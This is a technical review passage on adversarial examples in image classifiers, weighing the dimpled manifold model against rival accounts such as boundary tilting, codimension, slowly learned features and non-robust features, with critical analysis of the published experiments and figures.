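The gap between 94.8% and 12.86% is again hard to interpret because the budgets for codes and pixels have no common unit. A larger budget would not have closed it, however, since none of the nine attack strengths pushed accuracy below 94.8%. A search that kept the true label fixed throughout might have narrowed the gap by finding more errors. The attack pushed the network away from the drawing's original label and checked the true label only afterwards, so some of its effort went into drawings whose true class had changed.

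The task also limits how far the results apply. Whether a curve crosses itself is a single geometric question with an exact answer, but an ImageNet picture can show both a dog and a pile of cherries. Noise training also helped much less when other researchers tried it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Kindermans and Staats expect that networks would remain vulnerable to adversarial examples even with a larger and cleaner ImageNet.

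Studies with less training data found far more on-manifold errors. *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021) trained networks on about half a million pictures of 3D models, covering 11 kinds of object, rendered with random camera positions and lighting. A search then moved only the camera, within the range used in training, so the object and its label stayed the same. For a small standard network, the search turned 71% of correctly classified pictures into errors, moving the camera by less than 2% of its range on average. For one transformer, a newer type of network, it turned 85% into errors.

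These errors didn't cluster in views that people find difficult, such as upside-down objects. The paper nevertheless attributes them to closeness to the true boundary, as it does in its simpler experiments. In those, each class was a box of evenly spread points, and errors occurred only near the boundary. The explanation is hard to test for objects because, as the paper acknowledges, nobody can easily say where the boundary between two kinds of object lies.

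In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) built a dataset whose manifold is known exactly. They trained a generative model on ImageNet pictures and replaced each picture with the closest one the model could produce, so every image in the new dataset is on the model's manifold. When they attacked the codes from which the model generates images, a network trained on 69,480 of the new images kept only 0.3% accuracy, the same figure as in the ImageNet row of Xiao and colleagues' table. But they kept each original photograph's label without recalculating it for the attacked image, so an unknown share of the errors may come from images whose content had changed.

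On-manifold attacks thus succeeded on about 4% of the drawings with 66 million training images, on 71% of the rendered objects with half a million, and on nearly all the generated photographs with 70,000. This trend suggests that the amount of training data explains the difference, but the tasks, budgets and treatment of labels also differ. Kindermans and Staats report their on-manifold attack only for networks trained on the full set. Repeating it on the network trained on about 33,000 drawings would isolate the effect of data, since the manifold, labels and budget would stay the same.

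## Does the dimpled manifold model explain off-manifold errors?

Kindermans and Staats's network classified almost every drawing of a curve correctly, but misclassified most of them after a change too faint to see. Shamir and colleagues published the dimpled manifold model in 2021, and revised it in 2022, to explain how ordinary training produces this combination. They argue that training places a network's decision boundary right beside the data manifold because this makes the classes easier to separate, and that off-manifold errors are a side effect. The model fits many facts about adversarial examples, but the evidence for its proposed cause is much weaker, and the measurements on real images are close to what chance would produce.

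### A boundary that clings to the images

Shamir and colleagues argue that a classifier's decision boundary lies almost flat against the natural images. If those images formed a horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, the boundary would run close to the sheet, dipping slightly below each cat and rising slightly above each bowl of guacamole. To turn a cat into guacamole, an attacker would only have to push it down through its shallow dimple. In the usual picture, the boundary is a vertical wall through the sheet, with cats on one side and guacamole on the other, so the attacker has to move the cat sideways all the way to the wall.

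"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" compares training to metalwork. The decision boundary starts as a metal sheet in a random position. Suppose it starts well above the images in some region, so the network labels everything there guacamole. Every cat image is then misclassified, and each weight update on a cat image pushes the boundary down a little there, like a hammer blow. The guacamole images are already on the correct side and have no effect. After many blows, the sheet lies close to the images, which is the clinging phase. It then needs only small dents to pass below the cats and above the guacamole, which is the dimpling phase.

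A simple formula captures the geometry. Let h be the height of an image above the manifold, g(x) the network's score for "cat" minus its score for "guacamole" at position x on the manifold, and s the slope at which this difference changes with height. Close to the manifold,

f(x, h) ≈ g(x) + s·h,

and the boundary, where f is 0, lies at height h = −g(x)/s. If g is 2 for a cat and −2 for guacamole, and s is 10, the boundary passes 0.2 below the cat and 0.2 above the guacamole. If s rises to 100, the dimples are only 0.02 deep, although every label on the manifold stays the same. The formula also covers clinging. If g starts at −50 everywhere and s is 10, the boundary starts 5 units above the images, and it comes down as training brings g to moderate values.

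Shamir and colleagues looked for the two phases in a network trained on CIFAR-10. They merged the ten classes into two groups and measured the average distance from 100 images to the boundary after each pass through the training set. The distance fell at first and then stayed roughly constant. The dimpled manifold model predicts this pattern, but dimples can't be detected from an average distance, and a flat boundary that approached the images at a slant could produce the same pattern.

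### What the model explains

In this model, adversarial perturbations are tiny because the slope s is steep. They also have similar lengths for different pictures of cats, because the boundary beneath those pictures runs roughly parallel to the manifold.

The model is less successful at explaining what the perturbations look like. Most look like noise, even though one might expect a perturbation that turns a cat into guacamole to look green and mushy. Shamir and colleagues answer that the attack moves at right angles to the direction of real guacamole, and that a typical vector at right angles changes every pixel by a tiny, random-looking amount. Judging by their own appendix, though, much of the noise-like look comes from the attacker's limit on how much each pixel can change, which makes faint and strong changes equal in size. When they limited the perturbation's total length instead, it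 followed the outline of the object.

The model also explains why adversarial training reduces accuracy. Suppose the boundary passes a distance ε below a cat image, and the attack pushes the image another ε beyond the boundary. The network needs a dimple about 2ε deeper to label both the original and the perturbed image correctly. Deeper dimples force the boundary to turn more sharply between neighbouring cats and guacamole, so it may miss small clusters of images. The perturbed cats and guacamole do not overlap, because the attack moves cats down and guacamole up. Shamir and colleagues also use the model to explain why a network trained only on mislabelled adversarial images can classify ordinary ones.

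Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, report the related finding that training on off-manifold examples improves robustness, while training on on-manifold examples improves generalisation. They use this to explain why vision models lose accuracy on new images as they become more robust. The finding is consistent with deeper dimples, but also with any other account in which the two kinds of error have different causes.

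Shamir and colleagues say that people avoid off-manifold errors because their visual system has learned the manifold and projects what it sees back onto it. A perfect projection would completely remove a perturbation perpendicular to the manifold. Veerabadran and colleagues found that perturbations sway people slightly, so the projection is at best imperfect.

In the dimpled manifold model, the half-space below the real cat images is filled with what Shamir and colleagues call pseudo-guacamole, images that the network labels guacamole although they resemble no guacamole in the training set. They get this label only because the decision boundary had to pass below the cats. If the model is right, an off-manifold error shows how the network separates its training images but reveals almost nothing about its learned concept of guacamole.

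*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) objects that accounts like the dimpled manifold model can't be the full explanation, because adversarial examples also exist on the manifold. That is true, but it limits the model's scope without refuting it. Xiao and colleagues found that training against one kind of example hardly protects against the other, so an explanation of off-manifold errors need not also explain on-manifold ones.

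The transfer of adversarial examples between networks is a more serious difficulty for the model. Shamir and colleagues argue that the dimpled boundary has a single best shape, whatever the starting weights, because passing above one cluster never conflicts with passing below another. But if s changes sign in the formula, the boundary passes above the cats and below the guacamole, and every label on the manifold stays the same. Two networks could therefore learn mirror-image boundaries, and a perturbation that fooled one would make the other more confident in the right answer. In practice, though, perturbations often fool several networks in the same way. Shamir and colleagues call this the main remaining mystery and hope that the shared shape of the image manifold will explain it.

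### Does a steep slope make training easier?

The deflationary reading depends on Shamir and colleagues' causal claim that a steep perpendicular slope lets the network bend its boundary gently, which makes it easier to separate the classes.

The formula suggests otherwise for a flat manifold. Every training image has h = 0, so the slope, like the leftover weights in the toy example, affects neither the training scores nor the loss. The dimpled sheet must still cross the manifold between each cat and the neighbouring guacamole, along a line exactly as complicated as the one where a vertical wall would meet the manifold. The boundary looks gentler in the surrounding space, but the network still has to solve the same classification problem.

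Experiments by Melamed and colleagues support the same conclusion. They trained small networks on 7 points along a line in a plane and on 25 points in a plane in three-dimensional space, until every point was classified correctly by a fixed margin. With standard starting weights, the boundary passed close to the data in the perpendicular direction. With smaller starting weights, or with a penalty on large weights, it passed much farther away, and in some runs it was almost perpendicular to the data. All the networks reached the margin, so they did not need a boundary close to the data to learn these labels.

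They repeated the test with a three-layer network on random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space, and on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. When the first layer started with smaller weights, unrestricted attacks and attacks perpendicular to the data needed larger perturbations, but attacks within the data's subspace hardly changed. For data in a linear subspace, this is good causal evidence that off-manifold vulnerability comes from weights that training didn't change.

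Leftover starting weights may also explain the dimples pictured in *The Dimpled Manifold Model*, the revised version of Shamir and colleagues' paper. A network with 4,000 hidden neurons learned to classify points on a line halfway up a square, or on a plane halfway up a cube, and the plots show the boundary dipping and rising around the points as predicted. But if the starting weights came from the usual default range, which is −0.71 to 0.71 for two inputs, the perpendicular slope of such a network would typically be between 10 and 18 before any training. Scores of one or two units would then give dimples about 0.1 deep, even if training did not favour them.

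Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds, where training does affect these weights, as an open problem. Leftover weights are unlikely to fully explain adversarial examples in photographs. With a step size of 0.1 and a weight penalty of 0.0005, both common choices, each update multiplies an otherwise untouched weight by 0.99995. After 39,000 updates, or about 100 passes through CIFAR-10, the weight has shrunk about sevenfold, yet networks trained with such settings are still easy to attack.

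### Artificial images on curved manifolds

Shamir and colleagues' best evidence comes from artificial images whose manifold they knew exactly. Each image started as a code of 128 numbers between 0 and 1, and its class depended on whether the numbers averaged below 0.5. A fixed formula turned the code into 3,072 pixel values. After training a network, they took one attack step from each of 100 new images and compared the step's total length with the length of its on-manifold part. For a random step, the total length would be about 4.9 times the on-manifold length.

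| Formula for the pixels | Accuracy | Total length ÷ on-manifold length |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97% | 1.0001 |
| Linear, then sine waves | 94% | 32.8 |
| Linear, then polynomials | 93% | 18.1 |

In the linear case, the attack stayed on the manifold. Shamir and colleagues had expected this because a straight cut through the manifold separates the classes, so a network gains nothing from dimples. The result can be reconciled with Melamed and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees a leftover perpendicular slope for flat data, if the slope the network learned along the manifold was about 70 times steeper than the leftover one. Shamir and colleagues also used a different training algorithm and a small weight penalty, which the theorem for plain gradient descent does not cover.

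On the curved manifolds, adversarial steps did point more nearly perpendicular to the manifold than random steps. With sine waves, about 0.1% of the adversarial step's squared length lay along the manifold, compared with 4.2% for a random step. The attacks were also not just moving images towards training examples of the other class, since the adversarial perturbations in the sine-wave experiment were about 0.5 long and the two closest images in the dataset were more than 25 apart.

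However, a high ratio could come from a steep slope off the manifold or a shallow slope along it. In the sine-wave images, pixels brighten and darken repeatedly as the code changes, so an image usually moves a long way through pixel space before its class changes. A network that classifies the images correctly has to keep its score nearly constant over most of that distance, and this alone raises the ratio. The short perturbations show that the slope off the manifold was steep too. They don't show whether that steepness made learning easier, which one could test by penalising the slope and checking whether the network still learned the classes as quickly.

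### Do photographs behave the same way?

No formula describes the manifold of photographs, so Shamir and colleagues approximated it with autoencoders, which compressed each image into a code of 16 numbers for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. They changed one number in the code at a time and decoded the result to find directions that span the local manifold. They then ran three versions of projected gradient descent. One was unrestricted, one moved only along those directions, and one moved only perpendicular to them.

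Shamir and colleagues found that on-manifold adversarial perturbations had to be 3.64 times as long as unrestricted ones on MNIST, 6.23 times as long on CIFAR-10 and 5.70 times as long on ImageNet. Off-manifold perturbations had to be 1.01 to 1.03 times as long. They also split unrestricted perturbations into an on-manifold and an off-manifold part. The on-manifold part alone produced 8%, 4% and 2% of the total change in the scores, respectively. They conclude that adversarial perturbations change a network's classification mainly through their off-manifold part.

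These results are less independent than they look. Shamir and colleagues note that a classifier is almost linear within a small distance of an image, and for a linear classifier a single number determines all of them. Let R be the length of the best perturbation divided by the length of its on-manifold part. Then:

- an attack confined to the manifold needs R times the unrestricted length
- an attack confined to the perpendicular directions needs 1/√(1 − 1/R²) times that length
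- the on-manifold part of an ordinary perturbation produces 1/R² of its effect.

Shamir and colleagues also measured R. The table compares their results with what this rule predicts from their R and from an R of about √(n/k), which a classifier with no preference between directions would have.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, measured | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| R, by chance | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
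| Length of on-manifold attack, measured | 364% | 623% | 570% |
| Same, predicted from measured R | 368% | 559% | 550% |
| Same, by chance | 700% | 490% | 648% |
| Effect of on-manifold part, measured | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Same, predicted from measured R | 7.4% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Same, by chance | 2.0% | 4.2% | 2.4% |

The predictions from R come close to the measurements throughout, so the experiments amount to one finding about the direction of the gradient. R is larger than chance only on CIFAR-10; on MNIST and ImageNet, ordinary perturbations lie along the manifold more than random ones do. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST is an exception because a linear classifier can already do well on it, but they give no such reason for ImageNet. They also point out that any R above √2 means an angle of more than 45 degrees to the manifold, a threshold that random noise easily exceeds.

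The off-manifold part of a perturbation accounts for nearly all of its effect, as Shamir and colleagues say. But this is mainly because there are 24 to 49 times as many pixel dimensions as manifold dimensions, and the networks are not consistently more sensitive to directions perpendicular to the manifold. On the artificial curved manifolds, by contrast, R was four to seven times its chance value.

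#### How good was the approximated manifold?

A badly estimated manifold could hide a real preference. If the estimated directions were unrelated to the true ones, R would be near its chance value whatever the network did. The accuracy of the autoencoders therefore matters. Shamir and colleagues report it both as the average distance between an image and its reconstruction and as a mean squared error per pixel, but the typical distance calculated from the second figure disagrees with the first.

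| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of an ordinary perturbation | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.149 |
| Distance to the reconstruction, as stated | 2.1 | 7.88 | 38.76 |
| Distance implied by the mean squared error | 0.15 | 0.55 | 3.9 |

The larger distances are probably correct. A distance of 0.15 on MNIST would mean that a code of 16 numbers reproduces a handwritten digit to within about one grey level per pixel, which is implausibly exact. The squared errors would also match the larger distances if someone had divided them by the batch size one time too many, with batch sizes of 200, 200 and 100.

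By either measure, the distance between a picture and its reconstruction is greater than the length of the perturbation for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Using the stated distances, it is about 26 times greater for CIFAR-10 and 260 times greater for ImageNet. Some point on the autoencoder's surface may be closer to the picture than the reconstruction is, but probably not by that much. Shamir and colleagues calculated the manifold's directions at the reconstruction but applied them at the original picture, so the "on-manifold" attacks started well away from the approximated manifold and moved parallel to it.

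The autoencoders for photographs were also trained on only two classes each: planes and cars for CIFAR-10, and goldfish and white sharks for ImageNet. A change that makes a plane look more like a ship could count as off the manifold simply because the autoencoder was never trained to reconstruct ships.

The estimated directions still had some meaning. In the examples that Shamir and colleagues show, the on-manifold attack closed the top of a 7 into a loop to make a 9, and the on-manifold part of a perturbation from "plane" to "ship" tinted the grass blue like the sea. They say that the altered 7 really looks like a 9. If so, its true label changed too, and some of the extra length of on-manifold attacks may be the distance to a real member of another class. A network whose rule is roughly right on the manifold would be expected to show this with or without dimples.

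### Tilting along directions that hardly vary

A flat boundary can pass close to the data without any dimples if it is tilted, as Tanay and Griffin (2016) showed in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They measured tilt relative to the boundary of a classifier that gives each image the label of the nearer class average. This reference boundary is midway between the two averages and perpendicular to the line joining them. The larger the angle between another flat boundary and the reference boundary, the closer that other boundary comes to typical images.

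Tilting costs almost no accuracy if it happens in a direction in which the images hardly vary. Suppose the images' spread in the tilted direction is r times their spread in the direction that the classifier used before. For normally distributed data, tilting the boundary from an angle θ₁ to an angle θ₂ changes the labels of a share

(1/π) · [arctan(r · tan θ₂) − arctan(r · tan θ₁)]

of the images. With r = 0.001, a tilt from 9 to 81 degrees relabels only 0.2% of them. Yet it brings the boundary about 6.3 times closer to the class averages, provided that the averages do not differ in the tilted direction.

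Tilting is also plausible because it can improve the fit to the training data. A few hard-to-classify training images may happen to differ from the rest in some low-variance direction, and a tilted boundary can use that difference to classify them correctly. Tanay and Griffin found that linear classifiers trained with little regularisation overfit in this way and have adversarial examples very close to the original images. With strong regularisation, the boundary approached that of the reference classifier.

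They distinguish tilts that improve accuracy on the data from tilts that bring no benefit. If a tilt fits accidental patterns, the resulting errors come from overfitting. But if the low-variance direction really separates the classes, the errors come from a useful part of the network's rule, and an attacker is exploiting something true that the network has learned about cats. The dimpled manifold model rules out this second possibility when all images lie exactly on the manifold, because the perpendicular directions then carry no information about the class.

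The mathematics covers only linear classifiers, and Tanay and Griffin stress that their adversarial digits differ from those of deep networks. Their perturbations were plainly visible and looked like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7.

### The number of directions off the manifold

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) emphasize codimension, the ambient space's number of dimensions minus the manifold's. To be robust against perturbations of length up to ε, a classifier must be right everywhere in a tube of radius ε around the manifold. The tube has as many dimensions as an image has pixel values, even if the manifold has few. Training images on the manifold do not determine what a network does in the rest of the tube.

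As in the toy example, small slopes in many directions add up. If a CIFAR-10 network's score is about equally steep in every direction off a 128-dimensional manifold, a perturbation that combines all these directions needs to be only 1/54 as long as one that uses a single direction. This explanation doesn't require the score to be steeper perpendicular to the manifold than along it, so it fits the near-chance values of R on real images better than the dimpled manifold model.

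High codimension is not enough to produce off-manifold errors, however. Tanay and Griffin built two classes of 100 × 100 pixel images. The left half was noise in both classes, and the right half was all black in one and all white in the other. Thousands of directions lead off the manifold of such images, since the pixels on the right never vary independently. Yet a linear classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right-hand pixels equally. To change its answer, an attacker had to turn the right half past mid-grey, at which point people would change their answer too.

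Khoury and Hadfield-Menell likewise prove that a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image is robust if the training images cover the manifold densely enough. The required density depends on the dimension of the manifold, not on the number of pixels. Many directions off the manifold therefore make errors possible, but whether errors occur depends on how the classifier extends its rule into those directions.

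The same paper complicates the idea that the nearest natural image determines the correct label. Take two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, like those of Gilmer and colleagues. By ordinary distance, the boundary midway between them is 0.15 from each. If distance instead means the largest change in any one coordinate, as with a per-pixel limit, the boundary midway by this measure comes within 0.033 of the inner sphere. A point 0.05 outside the inner sphere along one axis is therefore closer to the inner sphere by the first measure but closer to the outer sphere by the second. No boundary can be as robust as possible under both measures, and the "correct" label of some off-manifold points depends on which distance is used.

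### Features that training reaches late

In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) trace off-manifold errors to useful features that training has not finished learning. They use "on-manifold" for directions in which the data vary a lot and "off-manifold" for directions in which the data vary little. In their example, a classifier has to tell birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but a large insect can have longer wings than a hummingbird, so the classifier needs a second feature, such as the presence of a beak, for the overlapping cases.

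Gradient descent learns the beak slowly because it uses the same step size for every weight, and that step must be small enough to keep training stable on the feature that varies most. Haldar and colleagues prove for linear models that the time needed to learn the low-variance feature grows with the square of the ratio between the two spreads. If wing length varies ten times as much as the beak feature, the beak takes on the order of 100 times as long to learn. Training can look finished before the classifier has learned the beak, because when 1% of the data overlap, wing length alone can bring the loss down to about 0.007. By then, the classifier may label every training example correctly, but with a boundary much too close to some of them.

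This account contradicts the dimpled manifold model about what an off-manifold error means. Haldar and colleagues take such an error to show that the network has only partly learned a real difference between the classes, and that more training on the same images would help. Shamir and colleagues' model gives no reason to expect that improvement, and in their CIFAR-10 experiment the distance to the boundary levelled off after the early epochs.

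Haldar and colleagues trained networks on ordinary images for up to 1,000 passes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 4,000 on CIFAR-10. Robustness kept rising long after test accuracy had stopped improving. It rose faster with a second-order method, which adjusts the step size to each direction. On MNIST, this method reached about 80% accuracy under attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.3, compared with the 3.5% that earlier work had reported for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, a network without adversarial training reached about 60% under attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels, more than the 47% they cite for an adversarially trained network.

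These figures are so high that they may be due to a flaw in the attack. Very long training can make a network so confident that the gradient of the loss, which guides the attack, shrinks almost to zero. Once the computer rounds it to zero, the attack stops changing the image, and the network looks robust even if a small perturbation would fool it. An attack that follows the gradient of the network's raw scores, or one that uses no gradients, would show whether the decision boundary had moved away from the images.

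Haldar and colleagues found no gain in networks with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals between layers during training. They attribute this to a different kind of boundary that such networks tend to learn. The published version, *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (2026), keeps the main claim and this exception. Since many modern image classifiers use batch normalisation, slow learning can't be the only reason for their off-manifold errors, even if the robustness figures are accurate.

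### Why does adversarial training help?

Each account explains differently why adversarial training works. Shamir and colleagues attribute its success to deeper dimples. Haldar and colleagues say that perturbed images spread the data out in the low-variance directions, so the network learns those directions sooner. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt. As evidence, the paper reports that adversarial examples lie closer to the image manifold when the network has trained against stronger attacks.

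That observation fits deeper dimples equally well. The depth of a dimple is the size of g(x) divided by s, so a network can deepen its dimples by reducing s. This also turns the gradient towards the manifold and makes the boundary steeper until, at s = 0, it is the vertical wall of the usual picture, so a very deep dimple and an untilted boundary are the same surface.

The accounts differ on whether the perpendicular slope was useful before adversarial training removed it. If it was left over from the starting weights, a network should do just as well without it, as in Melamed and colleagues' small experiments. If it reflected real differences between the classes, like the beak, removing it should reduce accuracy. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training reduced accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images by 11 percentage points. This suggests that the slope carried useful information,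 but the sharper turns around deeper dimples could also reduce accuracy. To decide between the accounts, we need to know whether the perturbations themselves contain information about the classes.

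## Do off-manifold perturbations carry information about real images?

An off-manifold perturbation that makes a network call a cat a deer can contain information about real deer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) tested this by training a second network on thousands of cats perturbed in this way and labelled "deer". The second network learned a good deal that helped it recognise real deer, which would not have happened if the first network's behaviour off the manifold had nothing to do with what it had learned about real images.

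### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, then made a new training set from the old one:

1. They chose a new class for each picture, such as "deer" for a picture of a cat.
2. They perturbed the picture so that the trained network classified it as a deer. The perturbation had a length of at most 0.5, or about two grey levels per colour value.
3. They stored the perturbed picture with the label "deer".

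To a person, the result looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The team trained a new network on these pictures alone, then tested it on the usual unperturbed photographs with correct labels. In one version, they chose each picture's new class at random, and in the other they shifted every class to the next one on the list, so all cats were labeled deer and all dogs were labeled frogs. They repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs into nine broad classes such as dogs and birds.

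| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so both networks did far better than chance there. The baseline for Restricted ImageNet is less clear, because 118 of its 203 original ImageNet classes are dog breeds. If the test set has the same number of pictures from each original class, always answering "dog" would score 58%.

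The shifted labels are a stricter test because, with random labels, a network could learn from the small changes that perturbations make to features people can see. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) give the example of a visible feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that a perturbation can change by 0.1. Random labels make the feature useless at first, but each perturbation then moves it slightly towards the picture's new label, which creates a weak correlation between the two. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) estimated that visible features explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random-label version.

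With shifted labels, such nudges are far too small to help. Every training picture of a cat still looks like a cat but has the label "deer". A network that relied on what people see would therefore call real cats deer and score close to 0%. The actual network gave the correct label to 43.7% of real pictures and the shifted label to 16.2%.

Ilyas and colleagues also made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network. A new network trained on those pictures gave real images the correct label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time. Perturbing and relabelling pictures is thus not enough by itself to teach a network to label real images correctly. The network trained on perturbations from an ordinary network learned about real images from something that ordinary networks are much more sensitive to than robust ones.

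### Predictive patterns that people do not see

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that photographs contain patterns that predict the class but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0,

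and robust if it stays useful when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation δ for each image:

average of [ smallest value of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second condition is called non-robust. Training favors useful features whether or not they are robust, so an ordinary network learns both kinds.

A small example shows why an accurate classifier would rely on such a feature. Suppose a coordinate a averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an independent coordinate b averages 0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.005. If both are normally distributed, a classifier that uses either one alone is right 97.7% of the time, and one that combines them optimally is right 99.8% of the time. The optimal classifier weights each coordinate by its average in the first class divided by its variance, which gives the score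 4a + 400b. A typical member of the first class scores 8. An attacker can reduce that to 0, the boundary between the classes, by lowering a by 2 or b by 0.02. A classifier that ignored b would be much harder to attack, but it would make about ten times as many errors.

If networks use features like b, their concepts also differ from people's on the manifold. Such a network correctly labels an unperturbed photograph of a deer partly because of a pattern that no person uses, and the adversarial example reveals a difference that was already there.

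Real examples vary slightly along b, so a change in b is strictly on-manifold. But an autoencoder with a short code would probably discard such slight variation, and the change would then count as off-manifold. Directions perpendicular to a flat manifold have no predictive value if the data lie exactly on it. On a curved manifold, a direction that is perpendicular at one image can run along the manifold at another, so it can still carry information about the class.

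Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the training data. For each training picture, they altered an unrelated picture until both produced nearly the same activity in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. An ordinary network trained on the altered pictures reached 85.4% accuracy on real test images and 21.9% under attacks of length 0.5. A network trained on the original pictures fell to 0% under the same attacks. As a control, they made altered pictures with an ordinary network instead, and training on those gave 87.7% accuracy and no robustness. All three networks had ordinary training, so the difference came from the pictures. Part of the vulnerability therefore depends on which features a network can learn from its training data.

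#### Is the definition too broad?

The previous section's formula for a dimpled boundary was f(x, h) ≈ g(x) + s·h, where h is the height above the manifold. On real images h is 0, so f equals g and predicts the class. If s is large, a tiny change in h reverses the prediction. By the definition above, this makes f a useful, non-robust feature, even though h, the input it is sensitive to, does not help predict the class of real images.

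*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) raised this problem of features that combine a robust, useful part with a sensitive, useless one. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) goes further and calls the definition vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all real data. Non-robust features in this sense therefore trivially exist, and the case for hidden patterns depends on the experiment with shifted labels.

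Engstrom and colleagues reply that the experiment rules out combined features. If a feature combined a useful part, g, with a useless part, h, they argue, the perturbation would reverse only h. The new network would then link g to the wrong label and mislabel real images. This argument works for a linear classifier that starts from zero weights, but Shamir and colleagues describe how it could fail for a network with a curved boundary.

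### A boundary rebuilt from shifted images

Shamir and colleagues explain the result without assuming any hidden patterns. Suppose there are two classes, cats and guacamole, and the first network's boundary passes 0.2 below each cat and 0.2 above each guacamole. The attack moves every cat to 0.4 below the manifold, where it gets the label "guacamole", and every guacamole to 0.4 above it, where it gets the label "cat".

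These shifted pictures form a new, warped manifold. The second network's boundary first follows this manifold closely and then develops dimples, as the dimpled manifold model says all boundaries do. If the new dimples are also 0.2 deep, the boundary passes 0.2 below the pictures labelled "cat" and 0.2 above those labelled "guacamole". It is therefore 0.2 above the real guacamole and 0.2 below the real cats, the same position as the first network's boundary. The second network then classifies real images correctly, even though every label in its training data looked wrong.

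The outcome depends on how deep the new dimples become. A flat boundary at height 0 would also separate all the shifted pictures and stay 0.4 away from each of them instead of 0.2. But every real image would then lie on the boundary, and the second network would have learned nothing about them. Shamir and colleagues support their explanation with a schematic drawing and do not measure where the second boundary runs. The drawing also fits random labels less well, because neighbouring cats would move in up to ten different directions and no longer form one smoothly shifted surface.

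Both explanations imply that an off-manifold perturbation carries information about real images, but they differ on what that information is. According to Ilyas and colleagues, it includes patterns in photographs that people miss. In the geometric explanation, the perturbation only shows which side of the first network's boundary each real image was on. If that network classifies real images well, its labels mostly match a person's, so the perturbation reveals no further difference between the network's concept and the person's on the manifold. Shamir and colleagues regard the explanations as complementary and suggest that the off-manifold dimensions correspond to the non-robust features. That can only be true if real images vary enough along those dimensions for the variation to predict something.

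#### Wrong labels also describe the network that produced them

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a new network can learn from another network's mistakes even without perturbations. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 only briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images it misclassified. A new network trained only on these images, labeled with the first network's wrong answers, reached 49.7% test accuracy.

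In another experiment, Wallace used a network trained on MNIST digits to label the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST, so a dress might be labelled an 8. A new network trained only on these labelled pictures recognised 91% of real digits. Pictures of clothes are far from the manifold of handwritten digits, so this is strong evidence that a network's behaviour far from its training data can depend on the concepts it learned from that data.

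Wallace interprets all these results as distillation, where training on one network's outputs transfers what it has learned to another network. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this restates their own hypothesis. They argue that a network can pass on only the features it uses, and that the new network would fail on real images if those features were not useful there.

One of Wallace's examples does not fit that reply. Wallace assigned random labels to 32 random points in a square, trained a small network to fit them all, and trained a second network on adversarial examples for the first. The second network gave 23 of the 32 original points their original labels. Guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time. No feature can predict random labels on new points, so the second network recovered part of the first one's boundary rather than a more general feature. This is one small example,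 but it shows that the geometric mechanism can work. Repeating the experiment with randomly labelled photographs would show how much of Ilyas and colleagues' result the mechanism could explain.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

To find perturbations that exploit the peculiarities of a single network, Nakkiran searched for perturbed pictures that fool one network while ten others, trained on the same data from different starting weights, still classify them correctly. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. The table compares these perturbations with standard ones, under a limit on either each pixel's change or the perturbation's total length. A "new network" is one that was not used to make the perturbations.

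| Perturbations | Fool the attacked network | Fool a new network | Correct labels after training on them | Shifted labels after training on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, limit per pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, limit per pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, limit on length | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, limit on length | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

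Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time but hardly ever fooled another. A network trained on the perturbed images with shifted labels learned only to match those labels to what a person would see in the pictures. Some adversarial perturbations therefore carry no usable information about real images. Buckner's conclusion from Ilyas and colleagues' work, that the features behind adversarial sensitivity are useful for natural data, holds only for some perturbations, although he called it unavoidable.

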